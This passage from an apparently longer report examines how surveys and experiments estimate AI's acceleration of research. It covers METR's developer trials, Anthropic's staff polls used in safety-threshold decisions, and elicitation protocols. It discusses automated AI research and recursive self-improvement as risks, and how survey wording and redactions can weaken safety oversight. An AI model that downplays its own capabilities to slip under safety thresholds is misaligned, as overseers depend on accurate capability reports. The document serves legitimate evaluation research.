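In the newer waves, a result can depend heavily on a short condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming that it happens this century. An expert who sees an 80% chance of it happening this century, and gives 2050 as the midpoint if it does, sees only a 40% chance of it happening by 2050. The milestone also excludes physical work, which makes it easier to reach than automating every occupation, for which Grace and colleagues reported 2116.

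In the same wave, the institute for the first time repeated a question from its first wave, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating a question word for word lets researchers track changes in opinion even if the wording biases every answer. The size of a change can still depend on the wording, as the shifts of 13 and 48 years in the Expert Survey show.

Murphy wrote in 2025 that the panel was also testing different wordings and that the institute would share more about the results. The panel has since turned to other subjects, most recently in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Grace also ran a 2024 wave of the Expert Survey and describes its results as "coming soon".

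For the panel's fourth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote questions about whether AI that helps to develop better AI could cause an explosion in capabilities. Other questions covered things that are easier to observe, such as technology companies' hiring and valuations. A company can hire fewer researchers because AI has made them more productive or because it has run out of money, so hiring forecasts alone are weak evidence about a speed-up.

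The panel's questions on scientific discovery come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous mathematics problems. In the Expert Survey, AI had to solve a long-standing problem of this kind "without more input from humans", and the combined forecast reached 50% only in 2050. Part of the difference may come from the two years of AI progress between the surveys, or from asking different people.

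If mathematicians solved one of these problems with substantial help from AI, the result would count under the panel's wording but not under the Expert Survey's.

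## Developers' predicted, perceived and measured speed-up

Experiments with wording show that people's answers depend on the question, but they don't show which answer is closest to the truth. Checking that requires measuring the speed-up, which is possible only with AI that already exists. The clearest comparison so far between developers' estimates and measured speed-up is a METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked experienced software developers how much time AI would save them, timed their work with and without it, and then asked how much time they thought it had saved.

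### A coin flip for each task

The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

Each developer first listed tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how many minutes of active work each task took, including any changes made after another developer reviewed the code.

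Listing the tasks before the coin flip matters because developers may split the same work into smaller pieces. This can increase the lines of code or pull requests, which some earlier studies counted, without developers getting more done. Random assignment should also make the two sets of tasks about equally hard, but with 246 tasks some difference is likely. Developers estimated that, without AI, the 136 tasks assigned to AI use would take an average of 116 minutes and the other 110 would take 106 minutes. The tasks with AI actually took 34% longer on average than those without it. After adjusting for the estimated difficulty, Becker and colleagues put the difference at 19%.

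### Forecast, belief and measurement

Before the work, the developers forecast that AI would reduce the time it took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%. Measurements showed that AI had increased it by 19%. Work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80.

Outside experts' forecasts were even further off. While the trial was still running, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts received a detailed description of the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and METR offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39% and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%, but the developers took longer with AI. Both groups may have relied on the same published evidence, since two earlier trials with artificial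 coding tasks had found time savings of 56% and 21%.

To compare these percentages with the speed-ups in surveys, we have to convert them:

**speed-up = 1 / (1 + change in time)**

A 24% reduction in completion time is a speed-up of 1/0.76, or 1.32x. A 19% increase gives 1/1.19, or 0.84x, which is below 1x because the work took longer.

| Estimate | Change in time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
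| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

A percentage speed-up can mean either a reduction in time or an increase in work per hour. METR's instructions to the outside experts described halving the time as a "100% speedup", but its paper reports changes in time, so the same change there would be a 50% speed-up. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, traces the most repeated productivity figure in its sources to a single exercise, in which developers finished 55% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. This could mean 55% less time (a 2.2x speed-up) or 55% more work per hour (a 1.55x speed-up).

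### Why people misjudged work they had just done

The developers did each task only once, so to judge how much AI had helped, they had to compare the time they remembered spending with the time they imagined the task would have taken without AI. One developer thought that working with an unfamiliar tool would have taken him three hours longer without AI. He may have been right, but he never did the task without AI to check.

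The developers' estimate of their speed-up after the trial was also close to their forecast. They may have started from what they expected and adjusted too little, as people do with other anchor values, though the trial didn't test this. The exit survey probably didn't push them towards reporting a speed-up because, unlike the biomedical questionnaire, it presented a slowdown as an ordinary answer. They had to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference.

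Another possibility is that working with AI felt easier, and the developers mistook less effort for less time. Screen recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, but one noticed no difference. After the study, 69% continued to use Cursor, but this doesn't show that they misjudged their speed, because they may have knowingly accepted slower work that was more pleasant. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence on the effort explanation unclear.

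Becker and colleagues also examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' optimism about AI. Developers could choose not to use AI even when the coin flip allowed it, so they could have stopped using it if they had noticed that it was slowing them down. Their optimism may therefore have contributed to the slowdown.

The other four reasons concern the code and the tools:

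- The developers knew the code very well, and AI slowed them down more on kinds of task they had often done before.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said that AI sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code.
- They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

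Becker and colleagues found evidence against six explanations for the slowdown, including cheating and unfamiliar editing software. Errors in the developers' timekeeping don't explain it either, since for the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% using the times developers reported and 25% using the length of the recordings.

These explanations are less certain than the overall result because they often rest on small subsets of the data. For instance, the only developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work faster with AI, which suggested that practice might eliminate the slowdown. After publication, a second developer corrected his reported experience upward to more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduced the estimated benefit for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

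The developers believed AI sped them up on average when it slowed them down, but they were much better at judging which tasks it would help with. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times.

### How far the 2025 result reaches

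The sample was small, at sixteen developers. The 95% confidence interval for the change in time runs from 2% to 39% longer, so it barely excludes zero. The interval was somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues used a method that allows for differences between developers. They estimate that three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. Even if the true change were only 2%, the favourable end of the interval, their belief in a 20% saving would still be far off.

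The setting was also unusual. People who have worked on the same million lines of code for years have less to gain from an assistant than people starting a small project or working with unfamiliar code. Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more in those cases, and stress that their trial is not evidence about most software work. Most tasks date from February and March 2025, and the tools have improved greatly since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models were still getting better quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

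These objections limit how far the trial's results apply to other people's work, or to anyone's work today. They do less to explain the misjudgement, because the developers were estimating the effect of those same tools on their own familiar code, and the outside experts knew the setting.

People's estimates don't always err upwards, however. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites a controlled experiment with GitHub Copilot in which participants underestimated the time they had saved. The systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) nevertheless finds positive effects of AI coding assistants most consistently in studies of perceived productivity, and substantially more neutral or negative results in studies that use objective measures or statistical tests. Part of this difference may arise because the studies measured different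 things. A developer who feels more productive may be thinking of the quality of the work, or of how tired she is at the end of the day.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the results and explain why they don't trust them.

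| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| New developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR describes these results as "a speedup of -18%" and −4%. Both figures mean that tasks took less time with AI, although a reader could easily mistake the minus sign for a slowdown. But both intervals include zero, and the interval for the original developers overlaps with the one from the first trial, so these results alone don't prove that AI had started to save time.

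The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Taking part meant doing about half of their tasks, chosen at random, without it, and some developers refused. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a developer has five tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a sixth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. Together, the six tasks take 30 hours without AI and 12 hours with it, a speed-up of 2.5x. If she withholds the sixth task, the trial measures a speed-up of 1x, even if she reports her times accurately.

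Developers in the first trial could tell which tasks suited AI, which makes it more plausible that the withheld tasks were the ones AI speeds up most. But developers' refusal to give up AI doesn't show how much time it saves. Most of the developers in 2025 kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down, so someone may refuse to give up AI because work without it is tedious.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI. Among the tasks they did submit, some developers were less likely to finish those where the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Others started an AI agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long either task took. Some also said that the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of tests or documentation, depended on whether they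 could use AI.

Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger than their estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. They base this partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that was misleading in 2025. They describe the new data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

METR considered several new designs, each with a weakness. Randomly assigning whole developers to work with or without AI would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to join. METR also looked for evidence that didn't require an experiment. In February 2026, one of its researchers examined whether 5,305 records of METR staff working with Claude Code could put an upper bound on the time that agents save.

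### What is known by late 2026

METR tested another of these designs in November 2026. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

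Nobody could withhold a task, and this design should also cause fewer refusals because nobody had to work without AI. But the 1.8x compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so the speed-up over working without AI depends on how much Opus 4.6 already helped. It would be 1.8x if Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, and 2.7x (1.5 × 1.8) if Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast on this task. The experiment was also a pilot with a single task, making a program run faster, which has a clear measure of success that many research tasks lack.

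Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. They found that both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A developer could therefore correctly report that she writes code much faster even if her team finishes its projects only slightly sooner.

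Even access to a company's internal data doesn't settle how much AI speeds up its research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a great deal of evidence that the public can't see, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experienced developers using early-2025 tools, and there is good reason to think that AI now speeds up much of their work. Nobody has an equally well-controlled estimate of how much faster these developers are with current AI than without it. Such an estimate will become harder to get as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

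### No correction factor for future AI

The trial does not show how to correct other estimates. The developers believed they had a speed-up of 1.25x, but the measured value was 0.84x, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5, or a difference of 0.41. Dividing the hundredfold speed-up in the Vienna questionnaire by 1.5 gives 67x, while subtracting 0.41 gives 99.6x, and the trial provides no basis for choosing between the two calculations. The participants in the Copilot experiment would need a correction in the opposite direction.

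The overestimate also depended on the circumstances, since the developers knew their code unusually well and the tools often failed in large projects. Someone imagining a far more capable AI might make different errors, such as overlooking how long experiments take or underestimating what the AI could do. People may also change their answers once they know about such errors. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they had the trial in mind.

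Experience with AI doesn't guarantee that people can tell whether it saves them time. The developers in the trial had used the tools for weeks on their own projects. A biologist who estimates the effect of a hypothetical AI has no such experience, so her confidence in a particular number should count for little. Her view of which parts of a project would gain most may be more useful, since the developers were fairly good at judging this. But they could try out their tools, whereas she would first have to guess what the AI can do.

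## Surveys of staff who already use AI in research

People who already use AI in their research can judge it from experience, unlike the biologist who judges a hypothetical system, but they can still misjudge its effect. The developers in METR's randomised trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Surveys of AI users therefore need careful questions and, where possible, an outside check. METR ran the most detailed of these surveys. Anthropic has polled its own researchers about several generations of its models, and METR has since estimated how much faster those models are improving.

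### Three questions about value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, but had used AI to program for only 19 months and AI agents for seven.

METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined broadly as whatever respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The table paraphrases the value questions and shows which answers correspond to a value gain of 2x.

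| Question | Answer for a 2x gain |
|---|---|
| How many months would equally valuable work to last month's have taken you without AI? | Two months |
| How many copies of you, without AI, would your team need to replace you? | Two copies |
| What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI? | Half |

The questions about months and fractions should give the same result, since someone who would have needed two months to do the work without AI would have finished half of its value in one. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers. It had also expected higher answers to the question about copies, because people who share a job lose time coordinating, but found no clear difference. The three medians range from 1.4x to 2x, so the typical respondent's reported gain from AI ranges from 40% to 100% depending on the wording.

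The median speed-up was 3x. METR had expected speed to exceed value, because AI makes some tasks so quick that people do things they would otherwise have skipped. Its example is an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI:

**0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x**

The academic could truthfully report a speed-up of almost 4x, even if the website adds hardly anything to the research. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger. It also warns that the 3x median, unlike most of its main results, can shift with how strictly it filters out poor answers.

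Respondents answered one of the value questions for three years. The median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. They apparently expect slower growth than they remember, since growth at the remembered rate would bring the 2027 median to 3.1x.

The recalled 1.3x is close to the 1.25x that developers in METR's trial believed they had achieved in early 2025. METR treats this kind of agreement as a sign that the survey captures what people typically believe. The agreement doesn't show that those beliefs are accurate, since the trial measured 0.84x, a slowdown.

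### Checking the answers

METR gave each response penalty points for contradictions, such as reporting more experience with AI agents than with AI language models in general, or giving very different answers to two questions about value. It removed ten of 359 responses for having too many points. Only about a third of the responses had no problems. The most common problem was that the reported shares of working time added up to far more than 100%.

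These checks can catch careless answers, but not someone who mistakenly believes that AI has doubled the value of their work and says so consistently in three different ways. METR therefore looked more closely at the seven people who reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. Two had published work made with AI, and METR is confident that both overstated their gains. Two others made claims that didn't match its impression of what AI agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

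METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary. If salaries exactly matched the value of people's work, this trade would break even at a gain of 1.4x (1/0.71), the low end of the range from the value questions. METR considers this evidence weak because employers receive most of the benefit, an AI model guessed the salaries, and some people offered more than their entire estimated pay.

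METR offers four explanations for the low value gains that its own employees reported:

- They know about the trial and correct their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about the trial and correct too much.
- Their tasks differ from other people's.
- They are less able to shift their work towards tasks where AI helps a lot.

METR leans weakly towards the first, but the survey can't distinguish it from the second. Doing so would require measuring the speed-up of the same employees.

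The sample probably over-represents people with opinions about AI. About 2% of the people who got an email responded, but the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. METR suspects that people who finish such a survey have often thought a lot about the subject or have unusual views. Paying about 70% of participants an average of $200 each may have attracted some who were less interested. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code, and they reported larger gains than the rest.

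### Anthropic polls its own researchers

Anthropic releases each major model with a system card, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Several of these cards include surveys of the company's staff.

| Model | People surveyed | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users of Claude Code | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
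| Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | Median about 4x |

The last two figures aren't directly comparable, so their ratio doesn't show that Mythos Preview made people 1.6 times as productive as Opus 4.6 did. The figure for Mythos Preview is the median of 130 people's answers, while the one for Opus 4.6 is the mean of only 16, which one person can greatly affect. If only one respondent answered 8x, leaving that answer out would reduce the mean for Opus 4.6 from 2.5x to about 2.2x.

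The question about Mythos Preview was more precise than a request for a productivity multiplier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2026, employees from across its research teams estimated how much more output they produced with the model than they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The last condition matters because METR suspects that people in Anthropic's surveys have been thinking of the tasks they do now that they have AI, which inflates their estimates. That condition would exclude the academic's website. "Output" is still ambiguous, though, because running four times as many experiments doesn't necessarily produce four times as many useful findings.

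Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4x. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate the benefit of AI. Still, it finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what Anthropic means by productivity, and whether 4x is the company's own view or only a report of what employees said, which the system card left unclear. On one straightforward reading, the company would value having its AI as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now, without tiring. Few people answering a quick poll will have considered whether they would accept that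 exchange.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how much a speed-up can overstate the value of the work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Claude's work took a month, that is a speed-up of 48x. But Anthropic says the fixes wouldn't have been made otherwise, so the company evidently hadn't thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. Their value is therefore probably much smaller than the time saved suggests.

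### When the answers decide a safety level

Anthropic also used the Opus 4.6 survey as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate AI research, and therefore posed little risk of causing a catastrophe that way. The 16 employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in this survey. One was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, they would have chosen the same answer as people who thought it was zero. That difference matters greatly for a decision about catastrophic risk.

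The wording may also have lowered the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stricter safeguards, and the introduction described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this could have anchored employees towards understating what the model could do. Unlike the hundredfold speed-up in the Vienna questionnaire, this anchor was an expectation stated in words, and it would have lowered answers rather than raised them.

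Five of the 16 initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody contacted the people whose answers implied low risk, so any answers that understated the risk went uncorrected. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it warns that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

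One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of METR's own tests and because the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a key field of research.

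Answers to similar questions about Mythos Preview showed less agreement. In a separate survey, one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Alongside its survey results, Anthropic's system card for the model gives examples of it falling short of the company's own scientists and engineers. Readers can examine such examples for themselves, unlike an employee's overall impression.

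### No AI since when?

The speed-up people report also depends on which AI they imagine losing. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, surveyed four researchers at leading companies in late 2024. The researchers' median estimate was that AI was speeding up progress in algorithms by a factor of 1.15, compared with a world without any AI released after 2022.

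The scenario's website gave a speed-up of only 1.05x for December 2024, measured against a world without AI released after 2023. The figures of 1.05x and 1.15x are consistent if the AI released in 2023 sped up progress by about 10% (1.15/1.05 = 1.10). One member of the team didn't think AI from that year was particularly useful, so the baseline probably explains only part of the difference. The team had also given weight to its own views, and it suspected that respondents had confused faster work with faster progress. Other answers suggested that at least two of them had. A visitor to the website could easily have missed these details and read 1.05x as the total benefit of AI.

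The choice of baseline matters more as AI improves. The median value gain of 2x in METR's survey compares March 2026 with having no AI. Compared with March 2025, when respondents think they already had a gain of 1.3x, the gain is only about 1.5x. The 2x figure is the one needed to estimate how much a company would lose if its AI stopped working, and the 1.5x figure is the one needed to track how quickly AI's contribution is growing.

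### Twice the earlier pace

Surveys of individuals can't show how fast a company's models are improving. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR investigated this directly at Anthropic in 2026, spending more than eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. The evidence also included employee surveys (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), so the assessment isn't completely independent of what staff believed.

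METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The table shows how the estimate varies.

| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x |
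| 95% confidence interval | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| Values that wouldn't surprise METR | Around 1.3x or 3x |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. The choice of method adds more uncertainty, and at the lowest estimate, 1.1x, there would be almost no acceleration to explain. Bot Mutiny gives two possible reasons why the result is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

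The estimate also depends on which of Anthropic's own models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised it from about 1.7x to 1.9x. With only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Under the main estimate, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7x (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably influenced its start in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement by people who have seen the data, so this last step of the investigation is a small expert elicitation.

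Readers can't check much of that judgement because Anthropic redacted material to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also disclosed that one of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could affect METR's future access to companies.

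The result surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Unlike the developers in the trial, who overestimated AI's effect on their own tasks, these specialists seem to have underestimated its effect on a whole company.

### From 4x for a person to 2x for a company

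Employees who produce four times as much don't make their company's AI improve four times as fast, because research also needs computing power. With the weight of 0.55 for labour that Kwa used for Anthropic, a fourfold labour gain speeds up research on algorithms by about 2.1x (4^0.55). If algorithms contribute half of overall progress and growth in training compute the other half, the overall speed-up is smaller still:

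**(2.1 + 1) / 2 = about 1.6x**

The baselines also differ. Anthropic's staff compared their output with having no AI, but METR's comparison period runs until October 2025, and the staff were already using AI by then. If AI made them 1.3 times as productive in that period, their additional gain is about 3x, and the same calculation gives an overall speed-up of about 1.4x.

These results are below the 1.7x that METR's estimates imply for AI, but staff had better models in October than in March, and the weights are uncertain. The median answer in Forethought's interviews implied a labour weight of only about 0.25, at which a fourfold gain would give an overall speed-up of 1.2x. The surveys and the assessment are therefore compatible, but neither confirms the other.

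Average speedups also don't show whose work limits the team. Suppose four people in a team of five become four times as fast, but the fifth, who has to approve every large experiment, doesn't speed up at all. The median gain is 4x, yet the team can run no more large experiments than before. Similarly, Anthropic says its employees now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck, and that they come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

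*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds other possible bottlenecks, including data and the computing power needed to run the AI. The paper also relies on the staff survey, so an error in the survey can carry over into its technical forecasts. It uses the reported fourfold gain to estimate how much each point on the capability index raises research productivity. If the true gain were twofold, the estimate would fall from about 9% per point to 4.4% (2^(1/16) = 1.044), much further below the 15% that would let progress keep accelerating by itself.

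### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR had access to a private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

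The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. If the 1.97x estimate were as uncertain as METR's later one, and equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value exceeded 2. Anthropic believed the figure was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but not to zero. The public wording was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, which readers needed to judge whether the company had crossed its threshold.

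In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What METR would ask instead

METR mainly advises AI companies to define the quantity more carefully and ask about value. It acknowledges that value is harder to think about than time, and that even an accurate value gain for each employee would only be a proxy for the effect on AI progress. It also recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers, who are closer to being experts on what spending on AI achieves, instead of the people doing the work. Managers and productivity researchers might give more grounded answers, although a manager who fought for the AI budget has a reason to think it was well spent.

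For surveys that inform safety decisions, METR recommends neutral wording, more respondents, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. It also recommends that companies describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long. METR especially doubts that people can judge the most a model could achieve when they have hardly used it.

METR would shorten its survey, since many participants complained of fatigue, and repeat it with the same people. In March 2027, it could compare the gain they report with the 2.5x they had expected. This would test whether they can predict their own future answers, but it would not detect someone who overestimates the benefit by the same amount every year.

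METR also suggests taking away some respondents' AI access for a month, so that the question about giving up AI is no longer hypothetical. Respondents would face the consequences of their answers, and their employers could see how much less work gets done. To reduce reliance on self-reports, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

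## Formal protocols for scoring and combining experts

Risk analysts have long had to ask experts about quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as how far ice sheets will melt or when a volcano will become dangerous. They have developed protocols that specify how experts answer, what they learn from each other, and how their answers are combined. EFSA recommends three of these protocols, according to O'Hagan's *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019): Delphi, the Sheffield method and Cooke's classical model. A newer protocol, IDEA, is a variant of Delphi. The biomedical questionnaire did not follow any of these protocols.

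### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

In a Delphi exercise, experts answer separately and the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their answers, sometimes more than once, and the organisers average the final ones. Anonymity prevents experts from deferring to the most famous among them. The classic method collects only estimates, but EFSA's version counters overconfidence by having experts first state the full range they find plausible. Experts can anchor on the group's answers only after seeing the summary, so a later move towards the group's median may reflect either learning or anchoring.

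EFSA's first attempt at the email version failed, and O'Hagan reports that the experts had clearly either not read or not fully understood their written instructions.

The Sheffield method, or SHELF, relies on conversation instead. Four to eight experts meet for a workshop led by a trained facilitator, and proceed as follows:

1. They review a dossier of the evidence, so that they don't rely only on the studies they happen to remember.
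2. Each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper bound. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside. Anyone who could believe this should widen the range.
3. Each expert adds a median, then quartiles, which divide the range into four equally likely parts.
4. The facilitator reveals the answers and the experts explain their differences.
5. The group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, and the facilitator fits a probability curve to the result.

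Steps 2 and 3 guard against overconfidence and anchoring because the experts consider extremes before they have a preferred number to defend, and they supply every number themselves. Their two bounds can still anchor the median, but in opposite directions. The facilitator has to keep any one expert from dominating by interrupting talkative experts, drawing out quiet ones, and noticing when two people are repeating the same argument.

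O'Hagan's own example shows how hard this is. In 2014 he led five experts in estimating how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. The group gave a 20% chance that the rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one member had privately put the chance below 25%. O'Hagan questioned the figure, and the experts had reasons for keeping it, but the written record mentions neither. Readers therefore can't tell whether the discussion produced a good argument or merely agreement.

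IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". As Hemming and Burgman (2018) explain in *Who to Trust?*, experts clarify the question, answer privately, see how their answers compare with the others', and discuss the reasons with a facilitator. They then answer privately again, and analysts average the second answers. In the version that *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes, each person gives a lower bound, an upper bound and then a best estimate. The experts don't have to reach a consensus, so a forceful one can persuade the others but can't dictate the result.

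Hemming and Burgman report that these steps improved both best estimates and ranges when experts answered questions in their own fields. Discussion doesn't have to make people overconfident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of risks to New Zealand bays, found that experts became less certain even as their answers became more consistent. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues* used IDEA to have 33 people score developments in AI and national security, though they rated issues rather than estimating a measurable quantity.

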